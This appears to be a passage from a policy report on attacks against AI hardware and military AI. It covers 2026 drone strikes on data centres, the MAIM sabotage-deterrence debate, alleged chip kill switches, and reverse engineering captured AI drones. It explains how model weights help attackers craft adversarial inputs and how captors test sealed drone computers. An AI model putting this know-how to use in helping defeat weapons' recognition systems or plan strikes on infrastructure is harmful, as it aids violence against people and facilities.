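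The strikes have changed the design without stopping construction. The economics still favour the attacker. Two hundred megawatts is a fifth of the first phase, so its share of the cost is about $6 billion. Common estimates for an Iranian long-range drone run from $20,000 to $50,000. If each drone cost $50,000 and only one in a hundred got through, the attacker would spend $5 million per hit, but destroying just 0.1% of those buildings would do about $6 million of damage. The defender also has to pay for interceptors, many of which cost more than the drone.

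### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine attacked three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company that runs search, maps, taxis, payments and cloud services. Drones hit sites at Sasovo on 8 October 2026, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, but Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* (2026) reports that nine people were injured in the attack on the Kaluga region.

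Ukrainian strikes damaged three of Yandex's six data centres within four days. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites stopped working entirely and Kaluga lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Yandex had not restored its services by 12 October, and other companies' websites, including some news outlets, also had problems. Repairs will reportedly take months. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* describes disruption in other countries where Yandex operates.

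The attack also reached AI hardware. Yandex's three supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine struck, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The machines had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them when Yandex announced them in 2021, and American export controls make these chips hard for Russia to replace. Russia could try to smuggle in replacements, but it would pay more and wait longer than an ordinary customer.

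It is unclear how many of those chips are lost, because a strike on a building may not destroy every machine in it, and accelerators in a hall without electricity may still work. Martin expects the strikes to set Russian AI back but to have minimal effect on the global race, since Russia is, by a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate, as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

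### Attacks on AI, on the cloud, or retaliation?

Both attackers gave reasons, and neither said its main aim was to slow down AI. President Zelensky called the Sasovo strike a response in kind to Russian attacks, including attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Russia had described the data centre attacks as a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026).

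Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence work that uses Anthropic's model Claude. This is the best evidence that the Gulf strikes were attacks on AI. But the military can run that work in many places, and nobody has shown publicly that the damaged buildings hosted any of it. Iran may have believed the buildings did, or may have wanted a military justification for hitting a civilian company.

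The timing of later attacks points to retaliation. In spring the Guards threatened American technology companies, naming Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, and Verdict notes that a reported strike on Amazon in Bahrain came a day later. The Guards tied the strike to assassinations. Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* quotes their warning that they would punish the companies "much more severely" if "the assassinations persist". In July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that they presented this as revenge for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. Amazon didn't confirm the July attack at the time. The Guards had already announced the destruction of an Amazon data centre in Bahrain in spring,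 so their damage claims deserve some scepticism.

The choice of targets mostly fits a desire to disrupt cloud services, since an army can disturb daily life for millions of people by hitting a few data centres that handle payments and taxis. That motive doesn't explain the threat to Stargate UAE, which was still a building site in April and had few customers to cut off. Ukraine likewise hit an unfinished data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. In both cases the attacker was targeting future capacity, or simply something expensive.

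Iran also had a reason to frighten investors and governments. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes Iran's attacks on the Gulf monarchies as an attempt to push the United States towards a ceasefire. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that the attacks were meant to make global investors nervous about the Gulf's AI projects, but failed. Calling them a failure seems too confident. Investors haven't pulled out, but the UAE is rethinking its flagship campus, and Martin reports that insurance in the region has become more expensive.

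Iran attached conditions to its threats, which also suggests bargaining, since a government determined to destroy the Gulf's AI capacity would have little reason to offer to spare it. DataCentreNews UK reports that Iran threatened to attack Stargate UAE if America struck Iranian power and desalination plants. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

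Retaliation and pressure therefore explain most of what happened, with disruption of the cloud as the means. AI made the targets more valuable and prominent, and in Russia's case harder to replace, but both campaigns make sense without AI as a motive. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) presents the strikes on Russia as a story about AI. That fairly describes one effect of the strikes but is weak evidence of what Ukraine intended.

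### Sabotage to stop a rival's lead

States might also attack accelerators to prevent a rival from getting too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

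1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, would give the state that controlled it a decisive advantage. If that state lost control of it, every other state would be in danger too.
2. Rivals would learn of a serious attempt to build it before it succeeded.
3. They could stop or cripple the project by hacking it, sabotaging its power supply or, in the last resort, bombing its data centres.
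4. They would rather run the risks of sabotage than let the project finish.
5. Since every state can foresee this, none will make an all-out bid for dominance.

The size of the advantage is open to dispute. A state with nuclear weapons could still threaten a rival with superintelligent AI, and free models have so far followed the best ones within months. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the gap could widen very quickly once AI systems do AI research, because each generation would speed up the next. A lead of a few months may then be enough, but if using better AI still requires new factories, experiments and weapons, rivals have more time and less reason to attack.

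Detection has attracted more criticism. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that spies who count chips and watch power lines could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which needs no new building, or could mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and prompt a needless attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that a dangerous project would involve many people and a great deal of computing power, so a capable intelligence service could learn a lot about it. That is plausible for a large company that talks to customers and investors, but less so for a small team inside a military programme.

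David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the related problem of where to draw the line. If a state waits until AI research is fully automated, it may have too little time to act, so the line has to come earlier. But an earlier line also covers ordinary commercial work, which no leading power is likely to give up because of a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with a blurred line, as it did in the Cold War. A blurred line makes states cautious, but it also gives them more ways to misread each other.

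Critics also doubt that sabotage would work well enough. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, expect it to be unreliable, and a project can recover from it. In 2026, drones stopped several data centres for months, which shows that a middling power can disable a building. But customers moved their work elsewhere, and the UAE planned to disperse and fortify its data centres in response. If the leading AI powers did the same, each threat of sabotage would make the next one less effective. However, a training run that needs tens of thousands of tightly linked accelerators is harder to move than a food-delivery app, which restores some of the saboteur's advantage.

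The hardest step to accept is that a state would really attack. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in 2025. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. MAIM asks a state to strike first, on the basis of a forecast, at a nuclear power that has attacked nobody. A simple inequality shows what the decision depends on. Sabotage makes sense only if

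p × r × D > w × L

where p is the chance that sabotage works, r the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive lead, D the harm if it did, w the chance that sabotage leads to war and L the harm of that war. Suppose p is 50%, w is 10%, and a decisive lead would be twice as harmful as the war, so that D is 100 and L is 50. The right-hand side is 5. If the state puts r at 5%, the left-hand side is 2.5 and it holds back. At 20% the left-hand side is 10 and it attacks. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows r to within a factor of four, so two sensible governments could look at the same project and reach opposite decisions.

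Nobody has bombed a frontier AI laboratory to slow it down, and history doesn't settle whether a state would. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a nuclear weapon. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. The countries attacked were those least able to retaliate, and the same has been true of attacks on data centres so far. Iran hit American property in the Gulf rather than in Virginia, during a war that had already begun.

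Covert sabotage avoids some of this risk because the victim may not know who attacked, or even that an attack took place. It is therefore the more believable part of the argument, and Hendrycks and his co-authors treat bombing as a late step. However, a secret attack is a poor deterrent until the victim works out who did it and why.

### Arson and opponents of AI

Smaller groups can also attack a data centre, though they seldom achieve much. In October 2026 somebody tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, and Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. According to CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relies on. If Russia did commission the attack, it used arsonists because they are cheap and it can disown them, which is why states usually use them.

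In 2021, Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, hoping to take down about 70% of the internet. His explosives supplier was an undercover FBI agent, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Destroying the building would not have achieved his aim, because one data centre holds nothing like that share of the internet. His grievance was with the American government and had little to do with AI.

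People who object to AI have an easier target in the electricity grid. In January 2026, arsonists burned power cables in Berlin and cut off about 45,000 homes, some of them for days. A letter claiming the attack for the Vulkangruppe, a far-left group, criticised AI's energy use, among other things. The attack left households without heating, but large data centres generally have backup diesel generators, so it probably did more to make the group notorious than to disrupt any accelerators.

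The plausibility formula fits such people poorly, but it still helps compare their options. A protester who wants a company to stop building can object to its planning application, which is legal and sometimes works. A criminal who wants money can encrypt the company's files from abroad. Burning down a data centre is a bad choice for both, so this threat comes mainly from people who want the destruction itself, or from a state that pays others to carry it out.

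### A switch inside the chip

A supplier could in principle disable accelerators remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

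Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and its security chief, David Reber, later denied in a post that they contained kill switches or spyware. The regulator did not publish technical evidence of a shutdown function in the H20. It also had another reason to make the accusation, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and the hearing gave them grounds to hesitate before buying Nvidia's.

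The lack of evidence for a kill switch doesn't prove there isn't one, since a buyer could easily miss a small Trojan. But a data centre that keeps its accelerators off the internet and checks its updates would block an ordinary remote command to activate the switch, so the designers would need a timer or a trigger hidden in normal data. A timer would also disable friendly customers' chips, unless Nvidia put it only in chips bound for China.

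Nvidia would also risk its whole foreign business by including a kill switch, because every customer outside the United States would start looking for another supplier once it came to light. The company therefore has a motive to keep such a switch out. The American government has more reason to want one, because in a war over Taiwan it could stop every American accelerator in China at once without anyone crossing a border. That would be worth far more than bombing a few buildings. However, the government could use the switch only once, and it would also need many engineers to keep the secret at a company that has publicly opposed the idea.

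China fears that its imported chips could be disabled, but this is more likely to happen openly, through a law requiring exported chips to stop working when they fail a location check.

### In peace and in war

Data centres have already been attacked in wartime. A conservative count cited by CEOBS puts the number of attacks at 27 by 17 October 2026. An army that already has drones and an enemy data centre within range needs little more than the site's address. The risk of being caught, which deters thieves and most saboteurs, hardly matters to an army that announces its strikes. Data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine are plausible targets for as long as the conflicts there last, whether or not they run much AI. A site in the American or Chinese heartland is far safer, because an attacker would need longer-range weapons and would be starting or widening a war with a nuclear power.

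Competitors and states are unlikely to destroy accelerators openly in peacetime, because competitors would gain too little and states would risk too much. Arson attempts that a government can disown are likely to continue, but they will mostly hit warehouses, cables and small sites. A state might make an exception if it became convinced that a rival was months from a decisive lead. It would probably start with hacking or a recruited insider, and how much further it went would depend on an estimate that its own experts would dispute.

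## Reading the AI in captured weapons

A company that sells a smart camera hopes that nobody will take it apart. An army that fires an attack drone has to assume that somebody will, because the drone flies one way and sometimes lands without exploding. If 1% of drones come down with a readable computer, the chance that the enemy recovers at least one is

1 − 0.99^n

where n is the number of drones fired. After 300 drones, the chance is about 95%. The 1% is invented, but a weapon that an army uses in the thousands will probably reach an enemy laboratory sooner or later. An enemy can also bring an aircraft down deliberately. Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson (2023), in *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis*, cite reports that Iran captured a US drone by jamming its sensors and then feeding it false GPS coordinates.

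The captor has little reason to fear the law. *From War Booty to War Learning*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that a state may dismantle a captured radar to understand its design and appears equally entitled to reverse engineer captured AI. The expected loss from being caught, qL in the plausibility formula, is therefore close to zero. The cost C can still be high, because somebody has to recover wreckage that may contain live explosives, often within range of enemy fire.

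### Four reasons to open a captured computer

Whoever captures a weapon may want to defeat others of the same type, copy the technology, trace the suppliers or prove what the weapon's makers built it to do. Each aim requires different information, so encrypting the weapon's computer protects the owner against some aims better than others.

| Aim | What the captor needs | Does encryption help the owner? |
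|---|---|---|
| Defeating the weapon | The weights, or at least a working computer to test | Partly, because the captor can still run tests |
| Copying it | The model, the software and the circuit design | Yes for the model and software, hardly at all for the hardware |
| Tracing suppliers | Names, serial numbers and dates on the parts | No |
| Proving its purpose | Stored maps, a list of target types, or tests of what it attacks | Partly |

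Secrecy helps with the first two aims, since an enemy who learns that the captor has read its model can change it. Proof is useful only if the captor publishes it, and tracing suppliers usually means sharing the findings with foreign governments and companies. A captor therefore often has to choose between keeping its findings secret for use on the battlefield and disclosing them.

Military and commercial motives also differ. In a survey sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, Lillis and colleagues say that competitors want stolen models mainly to save money. In war, the success of missions is at stake too. Their examples include models that analyse radio signals to track targets or tell friend from foe, and they mention the danger that an enemy will impersonate an ally.

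### Fooling a model with and without its weights

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage. The neuron from earlier has inputs 1, 2 and 3, weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and an output of 0.5. To reduce the output to zero, an attacker lowers the first and third inputs, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. Changing each input by 0.625 is enough, because it lowers the total by 0.625 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know the weights might change some inputs in the wrong direction, and the effects would partly cancel out.

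This advantage grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron takes 10,000 pixels as input, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each pixel by only 0.01. If every change is in the right direction, the neuron's total moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundred times less. A person might not notice either change to the picture.

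Zuo and colleagues distinguished piracy from stealing a model in order to fool it, and measured how much the weights help with each. Their networks sorted small photographs into ten categories. They compared an attacker who had all the weights with one who knew only the architecture and had to train a substitute, using 5,000 pictures, another 40,000 generated from them, and the victim network's answers.

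Each attacker then made 1,000 doctored pictures that fooled their own copy of the model every time. The attacker with the weights had an exact copy, so all of those pictures also fooled the victim's model. Only about 20% of the pictures made with the substitute did. The weights made less difference to piracy, because the substitute was still right 75% of the time, compared with 94% for the original.

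The experiment dates from 2020 and used network designs that were already a few years old, so its exact figures may not apply to a current drone. It also understates what a captor can do with a sealed computer that still works, because the captor can test each doctored picture on the drone itself and keep those that succeed. If each picture has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

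An army that has captured nothing is much worse off. It might paint a lorry, park it in the open and wait for a drone. It could lose a lorry in each test, and if the drone misses, nobody can tell whether the paint or the wind was responsible. Capturing any working computer may therefore help an army more than then extracting the weights from it.

Small pixel changes that fool a model often stop working when a moving camera sees the object through rain or from a new angle, so a captor would probably look for cruder tricks. It could run thousands of simulated pictures of vehicles under different camouflage nets through the model and see which vehicles it fails to detect. It could also look for signals that the drones use among themselves. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russia's V2U drones appear to use visual markings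 to coordinate in groups. A defender who knew which markings the software recognises might put them on a decoy.

### The Molniya computers in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (*The New York Times*) that Ukrainian examiners concluded the drone had chosen its final target without a human pilot. Its operators had sent it to the petrol station, where it was most likely heading for the propane tanks.

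The examiners found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and comes from the same family as the boards used in the weight-extraction experiments. Ukrainian officials said its contents were unencrypted. They could see the terrain images that the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course. They also said they had found code showing the types of target the drone's makers had trained it to attack, including propane tanks.

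Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, lists further evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins.

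The hardware is well documented, but the account of what was stored on it depends on officials of a country at war with Russia. The hardware alone doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target. A drone without an antenna could also be flying to fixed coordinates, and a Jetson could be there only to help it navigate. The code listing the target types is the strongest evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

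The findings served mainly as proof. Kateryna Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians, and she called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with such systems. If the officials described the code accurately, it also shows that the makers had trained the drone to look for propane tanks, so the strike would be hard to dismiss as a navigation error.

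The findings also helped to trace suppliers. Nvidia said it doesn't sell the computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian intelligence had already found a Jetson in an upgraded Shahed-type attack drone. In August, Ukrainian intelligence reported another in a Russian S-71M cruise missile. The Insider notes that markings on the missile's Jetson show it was made in March 2025. It must have reached Russia within about 17 months of manufacture, long after Western export restrictions began, so it can't have come from an old stockpile. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China.

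Tracing can also turn up pirated parts. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) reports a Ukrainian finding that one Russian drone carried a Chinese copy of an Australian radio module. However, a serial number usually identifies only the first buyer. Nvidia says it can't track each device after the sale, and a smuggler can obtain devices through a single careless or dishonest reseller.

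It is harder to tell whether the findings helped Ukraine defeat the drones. Defenders who know that the drones look for propane tanks could cover or move the tanks, without having to compute doctored images. The terrain pictures might also show which routes the drones can fly, and so where to place guns. Ukraine has not said publicly that it did any of this, but it would have good reason to keep it secret. Copying was probably the least important aim, since anyone can buy a Jetson and Ukraine is already testing its own self-targeting drones.

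By publishing its findings, Ukraine also alerted Russia to the need to encrypt the files on later drones. The Molniya's files may have been unencrypted because of how the drone was first developed. Bondar describes it as an example of Russian drones that civilian engineers and volunteers develop in garages before the state gets involved, and such groups may care more about getting a drone to work than about protecting its files if it is captured. Encrypted files also need a key, which a drone without a radio link has to carry with it. The crew could load the key just before launch and keep it only in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A captor would then usually find encrypted files without the key, but could recover the key if the drone landed with its battery still connected.

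### A Russian claim about Ukraine's Hornet

On 6 December 2026 Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer of the Russian drone developer ЦКБР, told the state news agency TASS that his engineers had in turn got into the onboard computer of a Hornet, one of Ukraine's attack drones. The Hornet is an American-designed drone made by Perennial Autonomy, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded and financed, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

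Vesti.ru reports Kuzyakin as saying that the engineers used neural networks to break into the computer and then put it into a "cybernetic sleep", in which it flew simulated missions, finding and destroying targets, until the team understood how it worked. He said this gave them access to protocols and data libraries that Ukraine's army had used.

The only evidence for this is Kuzyakin's word. He offered no code, pictures or test results, and neither Ukraine nor Perennial Autonomy appears to have confirmed or denied the claim. He also designs competing drones, so he benefits if people believe he can master an American one.

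The method is believable. Engineers can replace the pictures from a drone's camera with computer-generated ones and watch how the drone reacts, without needing the weights. They may also have had similar hardware to practise on. Life.ru's *В американских дронах Hornet нашли смартфонные чипы* (2026) reported in July that the Hornet's computer uses a chip found in most modern smartphones. Simulated flights alone would give Russia unlimited tests on a working computer, even if the claim about the data libraries is exaggerated.

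A few weeks earlier, in October, Kuzyakin had said the Hornet had no "smart AI", according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He said it flies a set distance from its starting point to a road, turns to follow the road, and then looks for the types of object in its database. If that is right, the database is more useful to Russia than the details of the network, because a vehicle that doesn't resemble any object in the database might pass unnoticed.

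According to Lenta.ru, the Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov suggested a different benefit, that Russia would learn which frequencies the Hornet uses and could adjust its jamming. But in June, Lenta.ru reported Kuzyakin as saying that Russian jamming doesn't affect the Hornet because it navigates optically. Better jamming might cut the drone's link to its operators but not stop it from reaching the road and searching for targets.

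Kuzyakin said his own aim was copying. Life.ru reports that he wants to learn from the American designers' achievements and mistakes while developing highly autonomous Russian drones. This resembles piracy, but without the usual commercial harm, because Perennial Autonomy would lose few if any sales to a Russian drone that used its recognition software. The harm would fall on Ukrainian soldiers, who would face a better drone.

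The fourth aim, proof, is missing from the December claim. According to *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026), Kuzyakin had alleged in July that the Hornet's software might pick out a civilian bus, even one carrying children. With access to the drone's list of target types, he could have tried to support that accusation. He may be holding the evidence back, but he may also not have obtained the list, or the list may not include buses.

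### What American anti-tamper policy protects

The United States has planned for this kind of loss for decades. Anti-tamper measures stop an enemy from learning the secrets of captured equipment, or delay it. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), lists the development of countermeasures, unintended technology transfer and alteration of a system as possible results of reverse engineering. The directive also covers weapons that the United States sells abroad.

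The policy protects only "critical program information", which the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines as the elements of a system that give American forces their technical advantage. These can include software algorithms and specific hardware, either on the weapon itself or on training and maintenance equipment. A neural network that recognises targets could clearly qualify. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* says that such information is normally unique to the department and appears to exclude unmodified commercial products. If so, an ordinary Jetson would fall outside the policy, though the model running on it might not.

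How much protection a system gets depends on judgements of its exposure and of the consequence of compromise. Exposure is the likelihood that an enemy will get hold of the system, and the consequence includes the time and resources the United States would need to regain its advantage. A cheap attack drone has very high exposure but may contain little that its makers can't replace. A stealth aircraft is much less likely to fall into enemy hands, but making up for the loss of its secrets could take years of work.

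The three gains overlap with the four goals of physical attacks, although they divide the subject differently:

- Developing countermeasures begins with access to the model and ends in disruption, when the enemy uses what it learned to make other weapons miss or fail.
- Technology transfer is access if the enemy only studies the design, and comes close to piracy if the enemy manufactures copies.
- Alteration can lead to wrong results if somebody tampers with a weapon that its owner will use again. It can also be unauthorised use. A foreign customer might, for example, remove a restriction that the United States had built into an exported missile, much as a Tesla owner unlocks a driving feature.

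The list omits simple destruction, since an enemy can bomb a data centre or shoot down a drone without reverse engineering anything. It also omits tracing suppliers and proving what a weapon does. American forces buy most of their parts openly, so a traced serial number would harm them less than it would an army that depends on smuggled chips. They might worry more about proof if one of their autonomous weapons killed civilians, but a policy for preserving technical advantage isn't designed to address that.

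The directive's aim of preventing "or delaying" exploitation implies that a well-equipped enemy may eventually succeed. The department's web page *What Is Anti Tamper* describes the benefit as added longevity for the protected technology. Delay is most valuable when the technology will soon change anyway.

### Whether frequent updates make capture pointless

Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia change their designs quickly, so a captured model may be out of date before anyone can exploit it. This objection is a strong one for countermeasures. If the maker replaces the model every T weeks, and the captor needs d weeks to recover a drone, read it and get a countermeasure to the front, the countermeasure works for about

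T − d

weeks in each cycle. With a new model every six weeks and a delay of four, the captor benefits for two weeks. If the maker updates every three weeks, the captor gets nothing. The formula assumes that the first drone with each new model falls into enemy hands almost immediately, which is realistic only for weapons that an army uses in large numbers.

But captors can speed up too. If AI tools cut the delay from four weeks to one, the countermeasure works for five weeks out of six. Anti-tamper measures lengthen the delay, so even imperfect protection can be worthwhile on a drone that changes often.

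An update also has to change whatever the countermeasure exploits. A retrained model may still use the same camera, architecture and training pictures, and so have many of the same blind spots. In the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, about a fifth of the doctored pictures worked on a network that the attacker had never read. They would probably work more often on a new version that starts from the old one's weights. If the update only adds a new vehicle to the target list, a camouflage net that hid lorries before the update will probably still hide them.

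The objection fails most clearly for weapons that go years without an update. A missile may sit in storage for a decade, and a naval mine may lie on the seabed, out of reach of software updates. An exported weapon may depend on a foreign supplier that has stopped supporting it. Safety-critical systems also need testing after each change, which can make monthly updates impractical. For any of these weapons, one captured unit could expose the whole stock, and replacing the model could take longer than the war.

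Frequent updates give even less protection against copying. The Lieber Institute points out that military models keep changing, but sees this as a reason capture matters more, because the captor can keep training the model and build on it. An old model that recognises tanks is still useful to an army that has no such model. The evidence in a captured weapon also stays valid after an update. New software in the Molniya would not change what its makers had trained the July drones to attack, and the date on the S-71M's Jetson would still show that somebody had got it past the export restrictions.
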